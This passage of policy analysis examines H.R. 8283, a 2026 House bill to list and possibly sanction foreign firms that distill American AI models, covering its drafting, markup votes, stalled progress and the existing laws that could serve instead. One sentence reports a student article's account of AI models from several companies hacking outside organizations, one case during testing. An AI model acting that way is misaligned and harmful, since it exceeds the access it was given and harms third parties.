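A drafting mistake seems the best explanation for the Entity List clause's wording, since the sanctions clause that follows cites both kinds of assessment. A government lawyer could argue that the phrase about the assessment's completion determines when the committee votes, not which attacks count, but then the citation of the routine assessments would serve no purpose. Congress could correct the mistake by citing both kinds of assessment in the Entity List clause. The June text that Huizenga submitted to the House still has the original wording.

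Any agency on the committee can already propose any of these labs for the Entity List, so the mistake would weaken the bill less than it appears. But without the correction, the agencies could avoid a vote on the labs in the first assessment by proposing none of them.

IAPS noticed a smaller inconsistency in the same clause, which refers to "entities", whereas the sanctions clause refers to "entities of concern". It recommended using the longer term in both. An independent reseller in Singapore that only supplies accounts is probably not an entity of concern, so this change might unintentionally stop the committee from considering it for the Entity List, which the present wording allows.

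### The gaps in the Attackers List

The public list would cover only those who "conducted or directed" attacks in the past year. A company that only sells accounts to a Chinese lab has done neither, so it would not appear, even if the assessment found that it had knowingly supplied thousands of accounts. It could appear if it also collected Claude's answers to train a model or directed another firm to do so.

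This may be deliberate, since a list of every small vendor on Taobao would be long and soon out of date. But the largest resellers are among the most useful names to publish, because an American AI company already knows that DeepSeek is a possible distiller but is less likely to know which intermediary in Hong Kong is opening accounts for it. The report to Congress would include providers that are entities of concern, but the public might never see that report.

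The one-year limit could also keep DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax off the list. If State finished its assessment in June 2027, more than a year would have passed since Anthropic described their campaigns, so those campaigns alone would not be enough to list the three labs. The agencies would need evidence of later attacks, which they might well have.

The three measures would therefore reach different groups of people and cover different periods:

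| Measure | Who it reaches | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers List | Entities of concern that conducted or directed attacks | Past year |
| Compulsory Entity List vote | Attackers, providers that helped them, and affiliates | After the first assessment, on a literal reading |
| Blocking sanctions | Entities of concern identified as attackers or account providers | No limit on past attacks |

The three labs could thus face blocking, the harshest measure, for the campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026, but those campaigns alone would not put the labs on the public list or require an Entity List vote.

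### Would the President have to declare an emergency?

Under the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, the President can use IEEPA's powers only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and only after declaring a national emergency over that threat. Casey (2024) also described the powers as available after such a declaration in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a report by Congress's research service.

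Under Huizenga's bill, the President may block property "pursuant to" IEEPA. The bill does not specify whether the President must declare an emergency first. Some other sanctions laws include a sentence stating that IEEPA's emergency requirement does not apply. The lack of such a sentence here suggests that the requirement still applies, since "pursuant to" ordinarily means that the President must follow the law's conditions when using its powers.

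It is also reasonable to read the clause as letting the President block distillers without declaring an emergency. If a declaration were required, the clause would add little, because IEEPA already allows blocking after one, and courts usually try to give each part of a law some effect. The Congressional Budget Office wrote that the bill would expand the administration's authority over transactions with sanctioned entities, which suggests it read the clause as adding to existing powers. But it was estimating costs and did not discuss the emergency requirement.

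The first reading seems more likely, but a President who wanted to impose sanctions could easily avoid the dispute by declaring an emergency over distillation. The ambiguity matters more if a President relies on the bill alone and a blocked company sues. Adding one sentence to the bill would remove the ambiguity.

### The dispute over evidence and appeals

Maldonado objected that the government would probably base the public list on disclosures from AI companies, not on evidence it had independently verified. Those companies compete with the firms they accuse. She warned that unexplained listings could harm wrongly identified organizations, raise due-process concerns and invite international legal challenges. She proposed publishing a summary of the evidence for each listing while protecting classified sources and methods.

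Just Security considered the bill's reports and list an improvement on current practice. Officials now base sanctions and Entity List decisions on unpublished files that often contain classified intelligence. With an unclassified report and regular updates, Congress could check whether the agencies applied the same method to each company. The government's findings would also make it harder for Beijing or the labs to dismiss the accusations as claims by American companies.

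These positions are compatible, since Just Security was comparing the bill with the present system and Maldonado was comparing it with a better bill. Just Security's argument is strongest for Congress, which would receive the report. The public would be guaranteed only the list, and the bill requires the list to display only "information about" each attacker, so a name, an address and a one-line accusation might be enough.

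The bill also states no way for a company on the Attackers List to contest its entry. A company on the Entity List can at least write to the committee with its reasons for removal, and Commerce must send a written decision. Removal is unlikely, because every agency must agree to it and the company cannot appeal the decision within the department. A company on the Attackers List might instead have to sue in an American court under the general law on agency decisions.

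This matters most when the accused firm has evidence that the agencies lack. If the start-up in Lyon had an email from Anthropic allowing it to train its chatbot on Claude's answers, it would probably fall outside the definition of an attack. But the agencies would not have to ask whether it had permission before publishing its name.

Congress could require officials to give a company a few weeks' notice and a chance to reply before adding it to the Attackers List. Officials have good reason not to warn a company before blocking its property, since it could move its money first, but the list itself freezes nothing. Congress could let them delay the notice when they were also preparing sanctions.

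A public summary of the evidence would be harder to write, because details of how a company detects distillation could help distillers avoid detection. So the bill's confidentiality rule is sensible. But Anthropic has already published an outline of its evidence against each lab. An equally detailed government summary would answer much of Maldonado's objection without giving distillers much help, as long as the agencies had checked the evidence themselves.

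## What happened at the committee markup of April 22, 2026?

A week after Huizenga introduced H.R. 8283, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on 22 measures in one meeting and sent all of them to the full House. The bill is the seventeenth measure in the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). Seventeen of the other 21 dealt with export controls or with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers them. The remaining four concerned semiconductor supply chains, exports of American AI, threats to the Baltic states, and the work of the US ambassador for cyberspace.

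Six of the bills have numbers between 8283 and 8289, so members probably introduced them together for this meeting. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the committee, offered a rewritten version of one bill. Democrats sponsored about a third of the package, including a bill from Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, to speed up the processing of export licenses. Huizenga sponsored a second bill, on semiconductor supply chains, and offered amendments to three measures.

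Some of the other bills would affect how well H.R. 8283 worked. H.R. 8169 would speed up decisions on proposals to add names to the Entity List or remove names from it. Three more would give the Bureau of Industry and Security more officers abroad, more freedom in hiring, and newer computer systems. If Congress passed H.R. 8283 without these, the bureau would have to assess distillers with its current staff and systems.

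### The missing vote

The committee approved Huizenga's bill, H.R. 8283, by 43 to 0. Forty-four members voted on most of the measures (19 of 22), including the bills listed just before and after H.R. 8283, so at least one member who voted on those bills did not vote on his. The committee's summary gives only vote totals, without names.

The most likely explanation is that a member was briefly absent. Two other bills also drew 43 votes, and a member who objected to H.R. 8283 could have voted no. According to Govly's *Markup on Various Measures* (2026), a summary from a service that tracks government business, the committee generally postponed its recorded votes. Committees often do this so that members can debate bills one at a time and then vote on several in a row. A member who leaves the room for a few minutes during the series can easily miss a vote.

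### What Amendment #88 changed

Before the final vote, the committee adopted one amendment to the bill, offered by Huizenga. It passed by voice vote, so there is no recorded count. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives has a drafting stamp of April 21 and makes ten short edits. Nine replace the State Department or its Secretary with the Commerce Department or its Secretary, and the tenth deletes a phrase from the sanctions clause.

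| Part of the bill | As introduced | As amended | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming further countries of concern | Secretary of State | Secretary of Commerce | 2 |
| First assessment of attackers and account sellers | Secretary of State | Secretary of Commerce | 1 |
| Starting point for the two-year look back at attacks and their consequences | Date on which State begins the assessment | Date on which Commerce begins it | 2 |
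| Maintaining the Attackers List | Secretary of State | Secretary of Commerce | 1 |
| Website that carries the list | State Department's | Commerce Department's | 2 |
| Duty to protect companies' confidential information in the list | Secretary of State | Secretary of Commerce | 1 |
| Blocking sanctions | President, "acting through the Secretary of State" | President | 1 |

The amendment would give Commerce nearly all the work under the bill. Commerce already had the job of consulting the companies, receiving their confidential reports and reporting to Congress. It would now also decide who had carried out attacks and publish their names. The text still does not expressly let Commerce pass the companies' reports to other agencies, but this gap is less serious because State would no longer need the reports to lead the first assessment.

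State would keep a smaller role. Commerce would have to coordinate with State and the other agencies on the Operating Committee for Export Policy, and State would still vote on additions to the Entity List. A little oddly, Commerce would now be responsible for an assessment that has to include a diplomatic strategy for working with allies, though State's diplomats would probably write much of it.

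Every other edit gives a task to Commerce. The edit to the sanctions clause instead removes a phrase in the introduced bill that would have had the President block property through the Secretary of State. The President could then choose who carries out the sanctions, and the natural choice would be OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office.

The amendment left the rest of the bill unchanged, including the deadlines, the terms-of-service test that would cover a start-up in Lyon, and the unclear reference to "such querying". The Entity List clause also kept its apparent mistake about which attacks require a vote. The summary includes failed and withdrawn amendments to other bills, but lists only Huizenga's for H.R. 8283, so it seems that nobody at the meeting proposed a safe harbor for researchers or any other change to the definition.

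Some later descriptions of the bill did not reflect the amendment. When FDD Action endorsed the bill on June 30, it still described the Secretary of State as leading the assessment and keeping the list. In May, the Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost of the approved version but wrote that both Commerce and State would report to Congress. The amended text gives that duty only to Commerce, though State would contribute to the report as one of the coordinating agencies.

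### What members said about the bill

Huizenga argued for the bill mostly by accusing China of theft. In his statement introducing it, quoted in PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models*, he accused China of economic coercion and "theft of US intellectual property". While the bill was still before the committee, he told WIRX that China "is best at going in and basically stealing it", in both traditional manufacturing and AI, and that this was how it got around patents.

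The comparison with patents is loose, because the bill's tests concern access and contracts, and it mentions patents only in a list of rights that an owner might hold. But Huizenga was careful about the penalties. The station reported that his bill would "allow discretionary sanctions" and create a "name and shame list", and both descriptions are accurate.

The introduced bill gave the Commerce Department most of the work with industry on defenses against distillation, and Huizenga's amendment gave Commerce the rest. WIRX also reported, however, that the bill would give the State Department a way to do this work.

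Moolenaar, the bill's first cosponsor, is not on the Foreign Affairs Committee but commented on its votes the same day. In the Select Committee on China's announcement, *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*, he called the package "a critical step toward strengthening America's technological edge" and thanked both Mast and Meeks for advancing it. Of the three bills the announcement highlighted, the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, came first, followed by a bill to reward people who report export violations, and then Huizenga's. That order fits the Select Committee's report from the previous week, which recommended the MATCH Act by name but not H.R. 8283.

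The next day the White House published its own memo on distillation, and Moolenaar gave the subject more attention. In the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026), he said the memo "complements the work my colleagues and I are doing in Congress" and promised to keep working on legislation that "restricts China's access to technology through distillation".

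Govly described bipartisan support for the package and said members discussed how to balance national security against the competitiveness of American industry. Members also raised concerns about the Bureau of Industry and Security's leadership and its capacity to enforce the rules. Govly did not connect these concerns to H.R. 8283 in particular, but they apply to it because the bill that members advanced that day would assign new investigations to the Commerce Department, which includes the bureau.

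### Why nobody voted against it

Ten of the 22 measures passed that day without a single no vote, so the 43 to 0 vote on H.R. 8283 does not show that members thought it better or more urgent than the rest of the package. Still, several other bills aimed at China met real opposition, including one that also tried to keep American know-how from foreign adversaries.

| Measure | What it would do | Vote |
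|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8283 | Identify, list and possibly sanction foreign firms that distill closed American models | 43–0 |
| H.R. 8287 | Require a report on how well semiconductor export controls on China are working | 43–0 |
| H.R. 5853 | Raise civil penalties for export violations | 44–0 |
| H.R. 8202 | Allow ten years to bring cases over export violations | 44–0 |
| H.R. 6996 | Promote exports of American AI systems and hardware | 37–7 |
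| H.R. 8170 (MATCH Act) | Bar sales of essential chipmaking equipment to China and other countries of concern | 36–8 |
| H.R. 6624 | Restrict exports of synthetic biology information and intellectual property to foreign entities of concern | 30–14 |
| H.R. 8036 | Let State, Defense and Energy submit proposed export rules to a cabinet-level review board | 25–19 |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published vote totals without reasons, so any explanation of these differences is an inference. The most plausible is that the divisive bills would interfere more directly with business that Americans can do today. Makers of chipmaking equipment would lose some sales under the MATCH Act, and H.R. 6624 could stop biotechnology companies from sharing information with foreign partners. H.R. 8283, by contrast, would mainly hurt foreign AI developers and account sellers, and some of America's largest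 AI companies had asked for help against them.

Two of the unanimous bills, which raise penalties and extend the time limit for prosecutions, affect only exporters who break the rules, and few members of Congress want to defend those exporters. The bills are therefore consistent with this explanation, even though American exporters don't welcome such measures. Members could see H.R. 8283 the same way, as a bill against cheats.

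H.R. 8283 probably also won votes because it requires little that anyone would find painful. Members who favored strong action could support it for the powers it offers, and those who worried about retaliation from Beijing could support it because no penalty was automatic. H.R. 8287, which would only require a report, passed by the same 43 to 0 vote. The MATCH Act, by contrast, would ban sales outright.

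H.R. 8036 seems to have divided the committee more over who controls export policy than over how tough it should be. The bill would give three other departments a route around Commerce when they want a new export rule. The vote may well have followed party lines. The committee also rejected an amendment from Greg Stanton, an Arizona Democrat, by 19 to 25, the exact reverse of the vote on H.R. 8036. Party-line voting by 25 Republicans and 19 Democrats would produce both results, although the same totals could arise in other ways. If those were the party numbers, at least 18 Democrats supported Huizenga's bill.

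Huizenga's amendment, which moved tasks to Commerce, passed on a voice vote and was probably uncontroversial. Commerce already runs the Entity List, so it makes administrative sense for it to handle the investigations too, whatever one thinks about the larger contest between departments. The amendment is therefore probably not closely connected to H.R. 8036, which would move influence away from Commerce.

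Cost does not seem to have worried members either. Between two and five members voted against each of the bills to expand or modernize the Bureau of Industry and Security, perhaps because they dislike spending more on the agency. H.R. 8283 would also require extra staff, but the Congressional Budget Office did not publish its cost estimate until five weeks after the vote.

The vote is good evidence that neither party objects to punishing foreign distillers. It reveals little about the questions that divide the bill's critics and supporters, such as whether a breach of a company's terms should be enough for sanctions. No member forced a vote on those questions, and the committee had the text for a week while also considering 21 other measures.

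### Cosponsors and endorsements

H.R. 8283 had three cosponsors, all Republicans, when the committee voted, and 12 by May 19. The *Congressional Record* issues for April 20, April 21, April 29, May 12 and May 19 list most of the additions. The bill tracker PolicyRisk lists the two added on May 11.

| Date in 2026 | Cosponsors added |
|---|---|
| April 15 | John Moolenaar (Republican, Michigan) |
| April 20 | Michael Lawler (Republican, New York) |
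| April 21 | Rick Crawford (Republican, Arkansas) |
| April 29 | Sydney Kamlager-Dove (Democrat, California); Darin LaHood (Republican, Illinois); Ben Cline (Republican, Virginia); Pat Harrigan (Republican, North Carolina) |
| May 11 | Michael McCaul (Republican, Texas); Barry Moore (Republican, Alabama) |
| May 12 | María Elvira Salazar (Republican, Florida); John James (Republican, Michigan) |
| May 19 | Max Miller (Republican, Ohio) |

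Lawler joined 11 other bills from the package on the same day, so his signature probably shows support for the package as a whole. Support from Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, and McCaul, who used to chair Foreign Affairs, carries some weight with colleagues who follow national security.

Kamlager-Dove is the only Democrat among the 12, and she signed on a week after the markup. Democrats had cosponsored other bills in the package before the vote. On April 20, for example, Meeks cosponsored Stanton's bill on chip controls and another Democrat's bill to help companies comply with export rules. Members often vote for bills they have not cosponsored, as Democrats did here in the unanimous vote, but the shortage of Democratic cosponsors for H.R. 8283 suggests that they were content to let Huizenga's bill pass without championing it.

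The outside group FDD Action formally endorsed the bill ten weeks after the committee voted. It argued that distillation lets Chinese laboratories get around American chip controls by copying American models instead of training their own. Connor Pfeiffer, its senior director of government relations, said the bill would "prevent China from stealing its way to AI dominance".

FDD Action's endorsement said the bill "imposes sanctions and penalties" that would make attackers lose more than they gain, but neither penalty is automatic. The endorsement also praised the bill for separating authorized research from theft. Maldonado, another supporter, wanted changes to that part of the bill.

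## What has happened to the bill since the committee vote?

H.R. 8283 has not become law, and there is no sign that the full House has voted on it. It appears not to have advanced since the committee vote on April 22. In June, Huizenga tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, but the House Rules Committee did not select his amendment for debate. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it, alone or as part of another bill, before January 3, 2027.

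| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 22, 2026 | House Foreign Affairs Committee votes to send the bill to the full House |
| May 28 | Congressional Budget Office publishes its cost estimate |
| June 16 | Drafting date on Huizenga's amendment to the defense bill |
| June 30 | FDD Action endorses the bill |
| July | House Rules Committee proposes terms of debate that exclude the amendment |
| October 22 | CyberScoop reports on a bipartisan bill for federal guidance on distillation |
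| November 3 | Democrats win control of both chambers |
| November 20 | Two House committees publish a joint report on Chinese AI models |
| January 3, 2027 | This Congress ends |

### The wait for a floor vote

As of May 28, the committee appears not to have filed its written report on H.R. 8283. The House normally waits for that report before putting a bill on a calendar, its list of measures ready for debate. The Congressional Budget Office, whose estimates usually go into these reports, still described the bill as "ordered reported" that day. It is unclear whether the committee has filed the report since.

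The House could still pass the bill without a committee report under "suspension of the rules", a procedure often used for widely supported bills. Debate is limited to 40 minutes, members cannot propose amendments from the floor, and the bill needs a two-thirds majority. The member who brings up the bill can include changes in the motion, so Huizenga could still correct the Entity List clause this way.

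Nobody on the Foreign Affairs Committee opposed the bill, so it would probably get the votes of two-thirds of the House. The delay seems to come from House leaders' priorities rather than a lack of votes.

The bill would be harder to pass in the Senate. The Senate can pass an uncontroversial bill quickly by unanimous consent, but a single senator can block that, and the alternative takes days of floor time that leaders usually save for larger matters. A senator could build support before the House acts by introducing the same text as a companion bill, but it is unclear whether any senator has introduced one. A companion bill would probably go to the Banking Committee, which H.R. 8283 names as the Senate committee to receive its reports.

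Outside supporters have kept calling for the bill's passage since FDD Action (2026) endorsed it in June. In November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass the bill and the government to put the Chinese labs on the Entity List.

Hansen's article, in a student magazine at Brown University, made a different argument from Huizenga's. It first described incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had hacked outside organizations, in OpenAI's case during testing in July. Hansen argued that if the United States kept its technology from foreign rivals, it would have more time to develop its own models safely. That argument depends on American companies using the extra time for safety, but nothing in the bill requires this, and they could use the time to release stronger models sooner.

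### The June amendment

The sponsor of a stalled bill has reason to attach it to the NDAA, because a provision that gets into the final version needs no floor time of its own in either chamber. Huizenga's 19-page amendment to the fiscal year 2027 NDAA, H.R. 8800, would have added his entire bill at the end as a new Division E.

The main change in the text he submitted to the House in June is that the Commerce Department would take on the tasks that the introduced bill gave the State Department. The committee had agreed to this change in April.

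#### The assessment

Under the introduced text, State could have finished the assessment on day 180, leaving Commerce 30 days to turn State's findings into a report to Congress. With Commerce in charge of both the assessment and the report, its staff could write the report as they investigated.

The change would also concentrate responsibility in the Commerce Department. Commerce would lead the assessment, with help from other agencies, and decide which foreign firms were attackers. Its Under Secretary for Industry and Security would then be responsible for getting the interagency committee to vote on adding those firms to the Entity List. The other agencies could outvote Commerce on that penalty.

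#### Further countries of concern

Commerce could add only countries that its export regulations listed as arms-embargoed on January 1, 2026. If the United States placed an arms embargo on another country in 2027, Commerce could not designate that country unless Congress changed the law.

The embargo list includes governments that the United States works with, such as Iraq's. The State Department would be more likely than the Commerce Department to worry about offending them, but any designation would have to follow from the assessment, so the State Department would have a chance to object.

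Whether Commerce had designated a country would matter most for account sellers. An independent Iranian reseller, like the one in Singapore, would probably fall outside the first assessment unless Commerce had designated Iran.

#### The list and the sanctions

The Attackers List would appear on Commerce's website instead of State's. Exporters and banks already check Commerce's lists when they screen customers, so they would be more likely to notice a new one there. On State's website, the list might have looked more like a diplomatic protest.

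The sanctions clause no longer refers to the President "acting through the Secretary of State". This probably makes little practical difference, since the Treasury would normally consult the State Department anyway.

#### What Huizenga left alone

Huizenga did not tidy up the text in the two months after the markup. It still lists the use of several accounts "in a coordinated matter" as a clue to an attacker's purpose, where the drafters surely meant "manner". It also defines "reexport", "in-country transfer" and "item", three terms from export control law, but never uses them. They may be left over from an earlier draft that contained its own export restrictions. None of this would do much harm, but it suggests that his office copied the approved bill into the format of the defense bill without reviewing it.

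### What the House Rules Committee allowed

In July the House Rules Committee proposed a rule setting the terms of debate for H.R. 8800. The rule allowed 320 amendments and barred all others, except formal motions that members use to get speaking time.

Huizenga's amendment on AI model theft is not on the list, so the House could not vote on it under this rule. The only listed amendment he leads would ease transfers of missile-related technology to Australia and the United Kingdom, America's partners in the AUKUS defense pact. He also cosponsors Michael McCaul's amendment on testing drones.

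The text of H.R. 8283 did not get into the House NDAA by another route either. The rule's starting text for the NDAA was Rules Committee Print 119–33, the document Huizenga had sought to amend. The rule also required the House clerk to add the text of S. 1383, which the House had already passed, to the end of the NDAA after debate ended. The House Rules Committee could have done the same for H.R. 8283 but did not.

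It gave no reasons for its choices. The amendment numbers run to at least 1,396, so it accepted fewer than one in four. The omission of Huizenga's proposal is therefore weak evidence that anyone opposed it.

Several amendments on AI security did get through:

- Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican who cosponsors H.R. 8283, would have the Pentagon's AI office give priority to tracking China's AI capabilities.
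- Erin Houchin of Indiana would have the Pentagon assess how well existing security frameworks protect AI data centers from foreign espionage.
- Ronny Jackson of Texas would have it issue voluntary guidance to help its AI contractors guard against spies and disloyal staff.

These are small tasks for the Pentagon, whereas Huizenga's amendment would give Commerce a large new job and add a sanctions provision. That may have counted against it, but the House Rules Committee allowed other amendments that were ambitious or had little to do with defense, including ones to renew the Defense Production Act, extend sales of a postage stamp that raises money for breast cancer research, and create a board to review government records on unidentified flying objects.

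Moolenaar is the lead sponsor of three listed amendments, on military construction in the Pacific, monitoring equipment on rail cars, and unmanned ground vehicles. Bob Latta's June amendment on cooperation between AI companies also appears to be missing from the list, since the alphabetical part goes directly from Nick Langworthy to Susie Lee.

The final NDAA could still include Huizenga's text, because House and Senate negotiators sometimes add provisions that neither chamber has passed. Such provisions usually need the support of the leaders of the committees responsible for their subject. Mast and Meeks, whose committee approved the bill unanimously, would have little reason to object. Huizenga would also need support from the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee.

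### Other bills on distillation

Two other proposals deal with distillation in different ways. On October 22, Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported on a bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) help companies defend themselves and would bring industry together to work on cyber defense. One of the sponsors told CyberScoop that it is "incredibly expensive" for American companies to stay ahead, and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. Harrigan, whose photograph accompanied the article, is probably one of the sponsors.

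The October bill overlaps with a small part of Huizenga's bill, H.R. 8283, which requires public guidance. NIST is part of the Commerce Department and would be a natural author for that guidance.

A bill limited to guidance should be easier to pass, because NIST can explain how to spot thousands of coordinated accounts without deciding whether DeepSeek controls them or whether a French start-up broke its contract. But guidance would not punish anyone, and it would help most if companies don't yet know how to stop distillation. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have already described fairly sophisticated detection methods, so smaller developers would probably benefit more.

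Moolenaar's bill, H.R. 9789, concerns economic espionage, which fits the Select Committee's April request that Congress treat large-scale distillation as industrial espionage. A criminal case would give the accused more protection than H.R. 8283 does, because prosecutors would have to prove their case in court. It would also be harder to bring against people in China, who are unlikely to appear for trial. Sanctions don't require the target to appear, which is a large part of their appeal.

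Congress could pass all three bills, since guidance, prosecution and sanctions don't conflict. But Congress has limited time for them, and members could treat the easiest one as a sufficient response. The October bill and H.R. 9789 have the same January deadline as Huizenga's bill.

### The joint report of November 20

In November, two House committees raised distillation again as part of a broader complaint about Chinese AI. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, announced a joint report by Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the Homeland Security Committee. They were mainly worried about American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models.

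The two committees had spent seven months on the investigation. They requested documents and briefings from the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies had used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. None of the three immediately responded to Smalley's request for comment.

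The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee compared these models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House Intelligence Committee had warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The two committees argued that AI models would be harder to remove, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

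One of the report's five findings is that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". This is a stronger claim than Toner would make to the Senate on public evidence. The committees also had classified briefings and a September advisory from three US security agencies, so they may know more than she did. But outsiders cannot check any evidence in the report's classified annex.

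According to the same finding, American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models. H.R. 8283 would not directly address this, because its penalties apply to foreign firms.

The report groups its recommendations under five headings:

| Recommendation | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Build the American alternative | 1 page |
| Know what is running | 3 pages |
| Share threat information and strengthen defenses | 5 pages |
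| Impose costs on illicit extraction | 1 page |
| Set durable rules and work with allies | 1 page |

The recommendation to penalize extraction comes closest to Huizenga's purpose. It does not by itself commit the committees to his bill, because the government could also penalize extraction through prosecutions or its existing sanctions powers. The committees wrote much more about defending American systems and tracking where companies use Chinese models than about punishing distillers, though length is a crude measure of importance.

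This emphasis makes sense given the report's main concern. Once a Chinese lab has released a model's weights, punishing the lab cannot take back the copies already downloaded. The report's example of a dangerous open-weight model came from Zhipu, a Chinese developer already on the Entity List. An American developer had reported in September that the model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

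### What happens when this Congress ends

If H.R. 8283 lapses on January 3, a member of the new House can reintroduce the text the next day. The bill would get a new number and go back to committee, and the 43 to 0 vote would have no formal effect. A committee that already knows a bill can move quickly, but the new committee will have different members and Democratic leadership.

Democratic control doesn't have to hurt the bill, since no Democrat on the committee voted against it in April. The larger risk is that the new majority will neglect it in favor of its own priorities. Kamlager-Dove, the one Democrat among the early cosponsors, would be a natural lead sponsor for a new version. Meeks would be the obvious choice to chair the committee.

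Moolenaar and Garbarino will no longer chair the committees that produced the November report, so they will lose control of those committees' agendas. The Select Committee on China is also not permanent, so the House would have to vote to continue it. The committee's interest in distillation has depended heavily on Moolenaar.

A Democratic majority might rewrite the bill. The current version leaves sanctions entirely to the President, and Democrats have more reason than Republicans to limit President Trump's discretion. They could require the President to impose sanctions, or to explain to Congress why he had not sanctioned a listed attacker. They could also require Commerce to publish its report. But no Democrat appears to have proposed such changes at the markup, so this is a guess based on the parties' incentives.

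The new majority would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. That gives Democrats a reason to keep the penalties optional, because the President is more likely to sign a bill that gives him new powers than one that requires him to use them.

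## What could the government already do without the bill?

Most of the penalties in H.R. 8283 already exist. The Commerce Department can put a Chinese lab on the Entity List, the President can freeze its property, and the Justice Department can prosecute people for fraud or trade secret theft. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that Washington "already has the necessary legal machinery" to sanction labs for industrial-scale fraud and should leave ordinary distillation alone.

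Existing laws fit distillation imperfectly because Congress wrote most of them with break-ins and stolen documents in mind. In distillation, the American company's own servers send out the model's answers, often to a paying customer.

| Existing power | What it allows | Hardest thing to prove against a distiller |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | License requirements for exports to a firm | The firm's control of the accounts |
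| IEEPA and the cyber sanctions order | Freezing a firm's property | "Misappropriation" of answers that a company sold |
| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | Sanctions that the President must impose or waive | A trade secret |
| Economic Espionage Act | Prosecution | A trade secret and, for the gravest charge, intent to benefit a foreign government |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | A lawsuit by the company | A trade secret that the lab got by improper means |
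| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Prosecution or a lawsuit | Access "without authorization" |
| Contract | A lawsuit or arbitration | The customer's real identity, and the company's loss |

### The Entity List and sanctions

The Entity List is the easiest of these to use, because Commerce needs only reasonable cause and doesn't have to show a crime, a trade secret or a broken contract. The hard part is connecting a lab to accounts that resellers opened, but the metadata Anthropic described in February would probably be enough to meet that standard.

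A listing is a less natural remedy, though, because it restricts what exporters may send to a firm, and selling someone a chatbot's answers is generally not an export of that kind. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, was already on the list when, according to US security agencies, it was distilling OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

The President could already impose sanctions under Executive Order 13694, in which President Obama declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity in 2015. Later presidents have extended and amended it. The order lets the Treasury block the property of foreigners whose "cyber-enabled" activities threaten US security or the economy, including by misappropriating proprietary information for commercial gain. Using it would avoid the question of whether H.R. 8283 requires a new emergency declaration.

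The Treasury would have to treat the answers as misappropriated even though the American company had supplied them. That is reasonable for a lab using 20,000 false accounts but hard to justify for the start-up in Lyon with its own paid account, which would hardly threaten the American economy anyway. The existing order is therefore narrower than the bill. The President could also declare a separate emergency over distillation. Just Security proposed a dedicated sanctions program of this kind, with Entity List additions as the first step.

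### Trade-secret laws

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 is tougher than H.R. 8283 where it applies. The President must report to Congress every year on foreign people and firms that knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens national security or the economy. He must impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on each firm named in the report, unless he waives them in the national interest. The twelve include blocking sanctions and placement on the Entity List.

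The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes stealing trade secrets a crime, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner sue. Both laws use essentially the same definition of a trade secret. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means.

A model's weights easily meet this definition, but a distiller never gets them. An answer about tax law that Claude would give any customer doesn't meet it. Hidden reasoning is more likely to qualify, because the companies conceal it.

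A company could also argue that millions of answers together reveal something secret even if no single answer does. *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) offers some precedent. In that case, a federal appeals court held that using a bot to copy a large part of an insurance-quote database could be trade-secret theft, even though anyone could look up individual quotes on a public website.

Even then, the lab must have used "improper means". The definition includes misrepresentation but excludes reverse engineering, which means taking a product apart to learn how it works. A lab that queries Claude under false names is arguably doing both, so it is hard to predict how a court would decide.

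To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must also show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. Evidence that Beijing knew about a lab's copying would not be enough, because the charge depends on what the lab's employees intended or knew. These laws work better against insiders who take confidential files. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) recalled one such case, the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

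### Computer fraud and wire fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is allowed to use a system does not break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose, so the Lyon start-up would almost certainly not be breaking it.

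The Chinese lab is in a weaker position, because Anthropic doesn't sell access in China and had banned many of the accounts. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found a company liable for continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it. But the lab could argue that every new account had a valid login until Anthropic closed it. The Supreme Court has left open whether a contract alone can make access unauthorized.

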